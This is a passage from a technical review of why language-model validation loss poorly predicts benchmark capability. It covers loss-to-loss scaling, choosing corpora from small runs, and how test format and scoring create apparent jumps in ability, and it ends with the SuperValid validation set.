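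The method of averaging can determine the result. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 14 on six domains and 391,171 on a seventh, which is the value one web-only model reached on academic papers. The average of the seven perplexities is about 55,900, almost all of it from the seventh domain. Averaging the losses first and then converting to perplexity gives about 60.

High perplexity in a domain may also have little to do with the domain's subject matter. The models had high perplexity on Gab, a social network with short posts, and lower perplexity on 4chan, where long discussion threads gave them more context. Magnusson and colleagues therefore advise against treating loss on a domain as a measure of the skills people value there. They also warn against choosing a domain whose loss correlates with a favorite benchmark and simply minimizing that loss, because the correlation may not hold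 for other training data.

### Predicting one loss from another

The shifted power law in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* saves a developer from having to test every model on everything. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted it to 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on six collections that ranged from general web pages to pure code. For a model trained on collection 0 and tested on text 1, the law is

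L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

L₀ is the model's loss on collection 0, and E₀ is the lowest loss any model could reach there. E₁|₀ is the loss on text 1 that remains with unlimited parameters and training on collection 0. Fitting the curve to trained models gives K and κ.

The term E₁|₀ quantifies the effect of distribution shift. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimate that a model trained on one collection can have much higher loss on a second collection than a model trained on that second collection, however low the first model's training loss becomes. They found such gaps even between SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, two broad mixtures that seem similar. Two models can therefore have the same in-distribution loss while their losses on the text that matters for a task approach different limits.

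The exponent κ determines how the benefit of further reducing the loss changes as the loss falls. To exaggerate the effect, suppose K is 1 and the model starts 1 nat above E₀. If κ is 2, the first half-nat reduction lowers the other loss by 0.75 nats and the second lowers it by 0.25. If κ is 0.5, the other loss falls by 0.29 nats and then 0.71. The curves from English web text to code showed diminishing returns, so improvements in predicting English eventually did little for code. The curves from training text to benchmark answers usually showed increasing returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late.

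They also compared pairs of models with the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training collections. The losses, each measured on the model's own collection, followed a similar formula, with κ between 0.88 and 1.13 and K between 0.55 and 1.72. With κ near 1 and K at 0.55, an increase in size and data that lowers the first model's loss by 0.10 nats lowers the second's by only about 0.055. The same reduction in nats can therefore represent very different amounts of progress on two collections.

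To test the method, they assumed a developer had already trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, but only eight small models on a new collection. They then predicted the answer loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on the new collection. The table gives the average relative error.

| Benchmark | Using the FineWeb-Edu training loss | Extrapolating the eight small models by compute | Assuming the new data make no difference |
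|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and technology | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

The last column also shows that changing the training collection, at the same model size and compute, changed the answer loss by about 9% to 25% on average. A developer can predict much of this difference from a few small runs. Using the older model's loss gave only modestly better predictions than extrapolating those runs, and slightly worse ones on one benchmark. All these predictions are for answer loss, and converting them into benchmark scores would add more error.

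### What moves the curve

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examines which choices change the relation between a model's loss on ordinary text and its answer loss on benchmarks. The researchers collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and plotted the average answer loss on ten benchmarks against the loss on FineWeb-Edu. Then they changed one factor at a time. If the new checkpoints fall on the old curve, the factor may change how quickly a model improves, but it does not change the benchmark loss to expect at a given FineWeb-Edu loss.

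| Factor | What they compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineWeb-Edu, C4 and versions of The Pile | Substantial |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens, and small variants | Moderate |
| Architecture | Llama and GPT, which are Transformers, and Mamba, which is not | Limited |
| Model size | About 60 million to 420 million parameters | Negligible |
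| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule and weight decay | Negligible |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues judge each factor's effect by how far the curves visibly move, and give no single number for it. Models trained on The Pile and on a deduplicated version of it fell on the same curve. Part of the tokenizer's effect may come from measuring loss per token, since splitting text differently changes that value.

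The result for training data is similarly complicated because FineWeb-Edu is in-distribution only for the models trained on it. Training on it should lower the FineWeb-Edu loss on the horizontal axis, which could move the curve without changing benchmark performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reached the same conclusions using C4 loss instead, so the importance of training data does not depend on validating with FineWeb-Edu. But the choice of validation text can still determine which training corpus looks better, as in the reversals Lourie and colleagues found.

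In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues consider it unlikely that other architectures would change the curve much, but they mostly report averages over multiple-choice benchmarks, which include no long calculations. Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model could lower its loss and worsen its arithmetic. *LLMs on the Line* also mentions an earlier finding that gradually adding layers during training changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

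### When the loss on the task itself misleads

Measuring loss on text from the task, the obvious response to distribution shift, can also fail to predict downstream capability. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found this for machine translation in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on mixtures of two languages. They then fine-tuned checkpoints to translate from English and measured the loss on held-out translations and BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences in a model's translation also occur in a human one.

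When the pretraining text was half English and half French, longer pretraining lowered the loss on French translations and raised BLEU. When the text was all English and the fine-tuning set was relatively small (42 million or 210 million tokens), the loss still fell smoothly, but BLEU stopped following its expected curve and sometimes got worse.

Isik and colleagues found that BLEU's penalty for short translations had no effect in any experiment, so the drop in BLEU came from less accurate word sequences. COMET, another measure of translation quality, showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that the loss measures how well the model predicts each word given the correct preceding words, while BLEU scores the model's own translation, in which an early mistake can affect later words.

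To measure how well the pretraining data fit a translation task, Isik and colleagues use the shares of the source language, P_s, and the target language, P_t:

alignment = P_s × P_t + 0.7P_s + 0.8P_t

For fit with English-to-French translation, an even mixture of the two languages scores 1, French alone 0.8, English alone 0.7, and German or Romanian alone 0. The BLEU curve broke with English, German or Romanian alone but not with French alone, which supports the idea that poor fit causes the break. For English-to-German translation, however, the curve held even with French or Romanian alone, which also score 0, so poorly matched data did not always break the curve.

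The experiments tested fine-tuned translation models, so they provide little evidence about how often answer loss fails to predict a base model's benchmark scores. They are useful because they separate two possible failures. Loss on general text may not predict loss on a task, and even a model with low task loss may write poor output.

### Choosing a corpus from small runs

Some researchers compare corpora by task scores alone. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of model designs and public corpora from 2019 to 2025. They measured each model by its average score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They rejected loss on a fixed text as a measure because the training data varied.

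At the largest compute budget Patel and Han tested, six years of improvements in training data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If this holds more widely, validation loss is hardest to use for the decisions that matter most, which are those about training data. But the models were small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because large models can learn from more of the available text.

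Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small experiments identify the better corpus. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether a small model predicted which corpus would give the billion-parameter models a higher average score on OLMES. Ranking the corpora by the scores of models with 150 million parameters was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used about 2% of the compute needed to train the larger models.

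This measure counts every wrong choice between two corpora equally, whether the difference between them is small or large. Some wrong choices are probably unavoidable, because scores at the largest size varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some corpora.

A ranking at one model size also cannot predict that a corpus that starts behind will later overtake another. Curve fitting could in principle, but Magnusson and colleagues tested eight curve-fitting methods and found that none led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute. One of these was the two-step method of predicting loss and then score.

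The difficulty of ranking corpora varied widely between benchmarks. Very small models could do it for ARC-Easy, but for BoolQ only partly trained models of the full size did better than guessing.

For small models, the best predictor was usually the probability the model gave to the correct answer, or to all the answer options together. With these measures, 0.01% of the compute was enough to choose the better corpus more than 80% of the time for MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP. Accuracy became the better predictor closer to the full size. On the coding tests, small models solved too few problems for accuracy to be useful, but their probabilities still helped distinguish the corpora.

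For two math benchmarks, no measurement of the small models predicted which corpus would give the larger models higher accuracy. Small-model measurements did predict which corpus would make the larger models assign more probability to correct answers, with over 80% of decisions right. A developer who measured only probabilities would have concluded that small models could be used to choose a corpus for math.

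DataDecide is good evidence that experiments that use little compute can rank corpora if they measure the right thing. But its successful measures were computed on benchmark questions, so it provides little support for ranking corpora by in-distribution validation loss. It also used only one ratio of training tokens to parameters and mostly multiple-choice tests.

### Similar text can be hard

A simple version of the distribution-shift explanation is that models do best on tasks whose text resembles their training data. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested this in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, using models trained on The Pile and C4. They measured similarity in six ways, including how often the same word pairs occurred, how close the texts' embeddings were, and how well a model predicted the question or the correct answer.

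The researchers first kept the task the same and changed the language of the text. A model had to decide whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, and the researchers translated the posts from English into six other languages. The model did best in English, which was by far the most similar to its mostly English training data, and its performance generally declined as they translated more of each post. Similarity to the training data therefore affected performance when the difficulty of the task stayed about the same.

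Similarity to the training data did not explain which tasks were difficult. Yauney and colleagues computed 30 correlations between similarity and performance across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Within each task, questions that closely resembled a training document were not consistently easier than the others.

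Another experiment with the forum posts shows how this can happen. Yauney and colleagues asked the model whether someone had written a post before or after noon. The text was nearly as similar to the training data as in the earlier experiment, but the model did no better than chance because the question is nearly impossible to answer from the text.

The negative result has limits. With fewer than 20 BIG-bench tasks, a correlation needed a magnitude of about 0.7 to be significant. The strongest was −0.67, between an instruction-tuned model's performance and the difference in word pairs, and its sign was consistent with the similarity explanation. The similarity measures were also inconsistent with each other, so a better measure might reveal a relation that these missed.

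The BIG-bench result is compatible with the evidence that training data matter. DataDecide tested models trained on different corpora on the same tasks, while the BIG-bench experiment compared tasks of different difficulty for a fixed corpus. More relevant data can make a model better at algebra even if algebra remains harder for it than classifying forum posts. The evidence therefore rules out predicting which tasks a model can do from their similarity to the training data alone, but it doesn't rule out the broader claim that changing the training data can change the downstream capability associated with a given loss.

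### Relevance, quality and exposure to the test

Replacing a corpus usually changes several things at once, such as the relevance of the data, their quality, and whether they include test questions. Suppose that adding science articles, removing garbled pages, and accidentally including benchmark questions would each raise a science score by two points. All three might lower the answer loss, and they would look equally good if compared by benchmark score. But the gain from including the questions might disappear on a new test.

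Comparing versions of one corpus helps narrow down the cause. DataDecide includes versions of the Dolma corpus with the code, the Reddit posts or a collection of instruction-style tasks removed, as well as web collections with stricter or looser filters. Even so, a filter that selects educational pages changes both the quality of the writing and the subjects covered, and either could explain its effect on a science benchmark.

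The best signals in DataDecide have the same ambiguity. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total probability of all answer options may reflect how much text on the subject a model was trained on, because even wrong options tend to contain relevant words. This total may be useful for choosing a corpus, but it does not show that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The gains that Patel and Han attribute to data are also hard to separate into causes. Developers of recent corpora train classifiers to select text that improves a model's performance. If they measure improvement on benchmarks like those in OLMES, some of the twelvefold gain could come from training text that more closely resembles the tests.

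Removing test text from the training data eliminates one possible cause of the mismatch between validation loss and capability, but only for the text removed. Magnusson and colleagues' cleaning for Paloma makes its losses more trustworthy, but the training data may still contain benchmark questions.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could add the same amount of science text to clean and noisy versions of a corpus, put a known number of test questions into some copies, train a model on each copy, and test every model on both those questions and newly written ones. As a step in this direction, Yauney and colleagues propose building training sets that are deliberately more or less similar to a particular task.

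## Studies that change the test format or scoring

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test measures it badly. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the test's format or scoring while keeping the model fixed. The model's validation loss and what it has learned stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the test. Some researchers conclude from such experiments that benchmarks cause much of the gap between loss and capability. They argue that ability improves about as smoothly as loss, and that the format or scoring rule makes the improvement look late, sudden or absent.

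### One question in three formats

ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, includes "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. An evaluator can test a base model on this question in three ways:

- In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the evaluator checks which letter the model considers most probable.
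- In the completion format, also called cloze, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator puts each option after it in turn and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.
- In free generation, the model writes an answer and a program compares it with the key.

Suppose a small model responds as follows, with invented numbers.

| Format | Model's response | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered | A 0.31, B 0.26, C 0.22, D 0.21 | Wrong |
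| Completion | iron 0.12, magma 0.05, basalt 0.01, quartz 0.01 | Right |
| Free generation | "It is mostly iron" | Wrong if the program requires exactly "iron", right if it searches for the word |

The model associates Earth's core with iron in every row. In the lettered format, it must also connect "iron" with "B", which it has not learned to do.

In the completion format, each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compare several corrections in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models. If the log-probability of "bathtub" is −3 and that of "whirlpool bath" is −5, "bathtub" wins without a correction. Dividing by the number of characters, including the space before each answer, gives −0.375 and −0.333, so "whirlpool bath" wins. Another method subtracts the answer's log-probability without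 the question, which helps answers that are unusual in any context.

Gu and colleagues tested 15 open base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on ten benchmarks, and chose one correction for each benchmark. On average, scores with these corrections were at most 1.1 percentage points lower than with the best correction for each model. The choice between lettered and completion formats affects scores far more.

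### When models learn to choose a letter

On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% in the lettered format and 69.0% in the completion format on the same questions. The eight weakest of the 15 models showed the opposite pattern, scoring close to chance in the lettered format but above chance in the completion format.

Published scores with the same name often come from different test formats. Gu and colleagues found two scores for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", meaning that the prompt contained 25 solved examples. Meta reported 78.6% in the lettered format, and a public leaderboard reported 60.2% in the completion format. The older Llama 2 13B scored nearly the same on the leaderboard, at 59.4%, but was 11 points behind in Meta's figures. If the two models had nearly equal losses, loss would appear to predict the leaderboard scores but not Meta's.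 Such differences in format may also help explain why Lourie and colleagues found different trends for the same task in two projects.

A single model can go through the same change during training. OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, although its score in the completion format was informative by then. Later the lettered score overtook the completion score, which leveled off.

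*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds a similar order with more formats. The model it studies became competent at completing statements of facts after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice after 868,000. It became competent at verifying facts only in a later stage of pretraining. A developer who tested only verification could therefore miss knowledge that the model had been able to express in other formats much earlier.

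OLMES deals with this by testing every model in both formats and keeping the higher score, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows the same rule. The rule is fair to models of different sizes, but it makes forecasting harder because a loss-to-score curve fitted to small models would mostly describe completion scores and could underestimate a larger model that scores higher when answering by letter.

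### Fifty correct steps in a row

All-or-nothing scoring can make a small difference in loss look like a large difference in ability. Suppose a task takes 50 one-token steps, and the answer is marked correct only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step (nats) | Expected wrong steps | Success on the whole task |
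|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

On a task that requires 50 correct steps, raising the accuracy per step from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the success rate from 7.7% to 60.5% but lowers the loss by only about 0.04 nats per step. If those steps are part of a 1,000-token document and nothing else changes, the average loss on the document falls by about 0.002 nats. Kaplan and colleagues saw about ten times as much variation in loss between random seeds.

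The steps in real tasks are not independent, which makes the score harder to predict from the loss. Suppose a second model gets every step right on half of the tasks and has an accuracy of 0.90 per step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 0.95 and its loss is 0.053 nats, almost the same as in the table's second row. But it completes about 50% of the tasks instead of 7.7%, because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer tasks. A model that can notice and correct its own mistakes would also do better than the formula predicts.

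### Jumps that come from the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) give an arithmetic explanation for emergent abilities. Researchers had used that term for abilities that small models seemed to lack and larger models suddenly had, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of getting one token right rises smoothly. The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly that probability raised to the power L, which for a long answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

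Schaeffer et al. (2023) tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family and two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly.

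Small tests can exaggerate a jump in capability. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 61% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so early progress is easy to miss. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic questions, every model in the family they tested did better than chance, even when they scored the answers by accuracy.

They also found that more than 92% of the abilities earlier claimed to emerge on BIG-Bench appeared under just two of its metrics. One requires the model's output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as most probable. This figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those metrics. They tested the effect of the metric more directly on LaMDA, a family of Google models. LaMDA's jumps in performance on several multiple-choice tasks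 disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others).

Finally, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately created jumps in the measured ability of a family of small image models. Larger models in the family reproduced pictures with steadily less error. When the researchers counted a picture as a success only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability appeared to emerge abruptly. This is good evidence that a metric can produce a jump without a sudden change in the models, but not that every reported jump arose this way. The researchers say explicitly that they do not rule out real emergent abilities.

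Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports other researchers' objections to the metric-based explanation. Jason Wei, who had compiled the list of claimed abilities, argues that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Partial credit gives 376 a higher score than −9.34 as an answer to 100 + 278, but neither is useful when the exact sum is needed. Tianshi Li points out that the explanation doesn't predict which metrics will show a jump, or when.

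The smooth curve, which comes from partial-credit scoring, is useful for tracking training progress because it shows improvement early. Someone who needs a 50-step task completed needs the steep curve, which shows the success rate for the whole task. A loss forecast does little to predict that rate without a good estimate of how errors accumulate.

### Wrong options matter too

Multiple-choice scores can also be hard to predict, even though the questions do not require many correct steps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace how the probability of the correct answer is converted into the final score. Using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute across a family's checkpoints.

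On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probabilities to ordinary probabilities did not change the order of the models, so rank correlations stayed the same. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Accuracy, which marks each answer right or wrong, weakened the correlation with compute further. The Brier score preserved more of the correlation than accuracy did, but could not recover what was lost in the division step.

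The division makes capability harder to predict because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and three wrong options 0.2 each answers correctly, but it fails if it still gives the correct option 0.4 and puts the other 0.6 on a single wrong one.

More training can raise the probabilities of both correct and wrong answers. Suppose the probability of the correct answer, "iron", rises from 0.02 to 0.04, while that of a wrong answer, "magma", rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69 nats, a large improvement, but the model now prefers the wrong answer. Xia and colleagues saw correct and incorrect options become more probable together for much of training. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that models with the same probability for a correct answer could differ by several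 orders of magnitude in the probability of the wrong ones.

These results concern individual questions, which are noisier than whole benchmarks. For example, if every checkpoint in a family answers a question correctly, accuracy on that question is constant and cannot correlate with compute, but the question does not make the total harder to predict. The researchers argue that changes in the wrong options do not simply cancel out when averaged over questions. They leave open how much including those options would improve forecasts.

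### Which step of a forecast fails

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast whole benchmark scores and measured the error at each step of the forecast. They predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They fitted their formulas to 16 runs with models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using the same data mixture and about 1% of the two target models' combined compute.

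The first step predicts the answer loss, in bits per byte, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second step uses an S-shaped curve to turn the answer loss into accuracy in the completion format. The table gives each error as a percentage of the true value. To calculate the error for the second step alone, the researchers supplied the target's true answer loss.

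| Benchmark | 7B: answer loss | 7B: accuracy from true loss | 7B: both steps | 13B: both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
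| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The forecast of the answer loss on OpenBookQA is excellent, but the second step, estimating accuracy from that loss, works poorly even with the true loss. The benchmark has only 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from the choice of questions alone.

On CommonsenseQA and ARC-Easy, most of the error comes from predicting the answer loss. The CommonsenseQA forecast is still fairly good because the fitted curve that converts loss into the forecast is shallow. At the curve's steepest point, an error of 0.1 bits per byte changes the forecast by about 5 points, compared with more than 11 on ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Challenge, both the loss prediction and the fitted curve fail, and their errors add up. On Social IQa and PIQA, the two errors partly cancel, so the final forecasts look better than the loss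 predictions and curves used to make them.

The forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 points for the 13B model across the eight benchmarks. The second-step errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where a small model's answer loss fluctuated more over its last ten checkpoints (the correlation was 0.82 for the 7B model). A developer can measure that fluctuation before training the large model to see which forecasts are likely to be less accurate.

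Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that includes the wrong options, which tests the explanation offered by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues. When the true value of this loss was known, it predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.75%, compared with 3.6% for ordinary answer loss. But accuracy changed so steeply with the new loss that small errors in forecasting the loss caused large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65 nats. On MMLU, the combined forecasts missed by 9.0 and 10.4 points, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 using ordinary answer loss. The wrong options therefore carry useful information, but including them in the loss did not improve the forecasts overall.

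Replacing answer loss with loss on C4 web text as the intermediate step reduced the average error to about 2 points for the 7B model and a little over 3 for the 13B model. Most of the gain came from the two ARC benchmarks, while forecasts for MMLU, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa got worse. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that C4 may overlap in subject with some of the tasks. All the models had the same data mixture, so the result does not show that C4 loss can be used to compare models trained on different data.

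The method failed with the lettered format because the small models scored at chance. Lettered accuracy rose rapidly at around 70,000 steps (about 290 billion tokens) in the 7B model and at around 20,000 steps (about 170 billion tokens) in the 13B model. Within each model, accuracy rose at nearly the same time on every benchmark. A model is unlikely to learn science and social common sense at the same time, so the models were probably learning to choose a letter.

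Even after this rise, the two models had different lettered accuracy at the same answer loss. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast lettered MMLU accuracy to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the first half of the 7B model's training and the first quarter of the 13B model's.

### Equal practice before the test

If unfamiliar formats lower some models' scores, giving every model the same practice should make the scores easier to compare. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, but not training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating.

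The researchers compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math examples for GSM8K.

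| Test and format | Gap at equal compute (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, free generation | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, lettered | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, completion | 0.1 | not tested |
| HellaSwag, completion | 1.2 | not tested |
| MMLU, completion | 0.8 | not tested |

The gaps that remained after practice were not statistically significant. The researchers also created a gap by taking the older models trained with the most compute and fine-tuning them on the practice material. At equal compute, the fine-tuned versions scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the older models before fine-tuning. Further practice for both sets reduced each difference to 0.6 points.

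The ARC and HellaSwag results are the best evidence that format was responsible, because changing only the format made the newer models' advantage appear. If those models had memorized the test questions, they should have had an advantage in the completion format too. The evidence from GSM8K is less clear, because training on 600,000 math examples (about 200 million tokens) probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format. Equal scores after this training therefore do not establish that the models were equally good at mathematics before it.

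Gu and colleagues found that completion scores level off for strong models, so the small gaps in the completion format could hide a real difference in knowledge among the best models.

Practice made scores easier to forecast from compute. Before practice, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much compute. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after. Since a model family's loss usually falls smoothly with compute, some apparent failures of loss to predict capability may come from unequal practice. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not measure the models' losses, so their study supports this only indirectly.

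Practice may also make model rankings more similar across tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) prepares models with reinforcement learning instead of labeled examples. Afterwards, rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of math problems, were substantially more consistent with each other.

### Jumps that remain, and skills that are real

Some jumps in performance still appear when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues used the Brier score, where lower is better, on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. The score improved before the models reached the threshold loss, but was still no better than guessing. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that gives 0.7 to an option chosen at random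 and 0.1 to each of the others averages 1.02. The second model can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the jump in MMLU scores remained when they used the Brier score, a smoother metric than accuracy. With the completion format, progress was smoother even when they measured accuracy. The jump on MMLU therefore seems to come mainly from models learning the lettered format.

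Other jumps are harder to attribute to test format or scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studies models trained to add numbers and tests them on longer sums. It scores each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, rather than by whether the answer is exactly right. This score changes smoothly if each token's loss does. The models' results still fell into two separate groups, so requiring exact answers had not caused the split. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise concludes that smooth metrics remove some jumps but not others.

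A more basic objection to blaming the benchmark is that handling a format is itself a capability. A program that needs a single letter cannot use an essay, even if the essay contains the right answer. Similarly, a model that can do each step of a calculation but rarely completes all of them does not help a customer.

How much a model's failure on a test matters depends on how easily the model can learn the missing skill. Learning to answer multiple-choice questions by letter takes relatively little practice, and developers usually teach models to follow formats during post-training. A base model's failure to do so is therefore weak evidence of how the finished model will perform. Completing 50 steps without an error requires each step to be very reliable, which brief training on the answer format would not achieve. Giving partial credit would raise the score of a model that lacks this reliability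 without making the model more useful.

Test format and scoring cannot explain every case in which loss and ability diverge. In Nakamura and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models, even the answer loss on math problems got worse as validation loss improved, and training with reinforcement learning did not remove the decline.

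## Trials of purpose-built validation sets

Researchers can also keep the benchmarks the same and change the text on which they measure loss. If ordinary validation loss predicts benchmark scores poorly because it covers the wrong text, loss on better-chosen text should predict them better. Several groups have tested this, and most report large improvements. But they also used the benchmarks to write, select or weight their text, so part of the improvement may come from information about the benchmarks that isn't used in ordinary validation loss.

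The simplest approach is to take the text from the benchmarks themselves. *MiniCPM4* (2025) measures loss on ScalingBench, a set built from benchmarks' validation examples, because the models used in experiments are often too small to score better than chance. It reports that benchmark scores followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against this loss.

### How SuperValid makes its text

SuperValid, which Sun and colleagues at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group released in May 2026, is more elaborate. They argue that ordinary validation loss mainly measures the probability a model assigns to text like its training data, which is different from competence in a field such as mathematics. They also distrust individual benchmarks, because a score reflects both knowledge of the subject and familiarity with the format, so they define a model's capability in a domain as its average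 score on several benchmarks and look for a loss that predicts that average.

They group 16 benchmarks into six domains: knowledge, basic mathematics, intermediate mathematics, code generation, code completion and reasoning. The grouping is debatable because the reasoning domain consists of PIQA and HellaSwag, and Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag as a memorization test.

SuperValid produces validation text for each domain in four stages:

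- **Extraction.** A language model reads a benchmark question and lists up to six concepts that someone would need to know to answer it.
- **Retrieval.** A search tool looks for passages about each concept in FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages.
- **Filtering.** A second language model discards passages that have little to do with the concept.
- **Expansion.** The first language model turns the remaining passages into study material, with key concepts, related facts, and at least ten new multiple-choice questions with answers.

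One benchmark question asks which disorder an obese person with a breathing-related sleep disorder most likely has. The extracted concepts include obstructive sleep apnea and narcolepsy, and the search finds an article about depression, anxiety and sleep apnea. The finished text defines sleep apnea, lists its main signs, and includes questions about which symptoms suggest it and who gets it. Knowing the subject would help a model with this text much more than memorizing the original question would.

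The full set has 86,102 samples. The average loss L on a domain's samples predicts the domain score through an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve:

predicted score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(α(L − β)))

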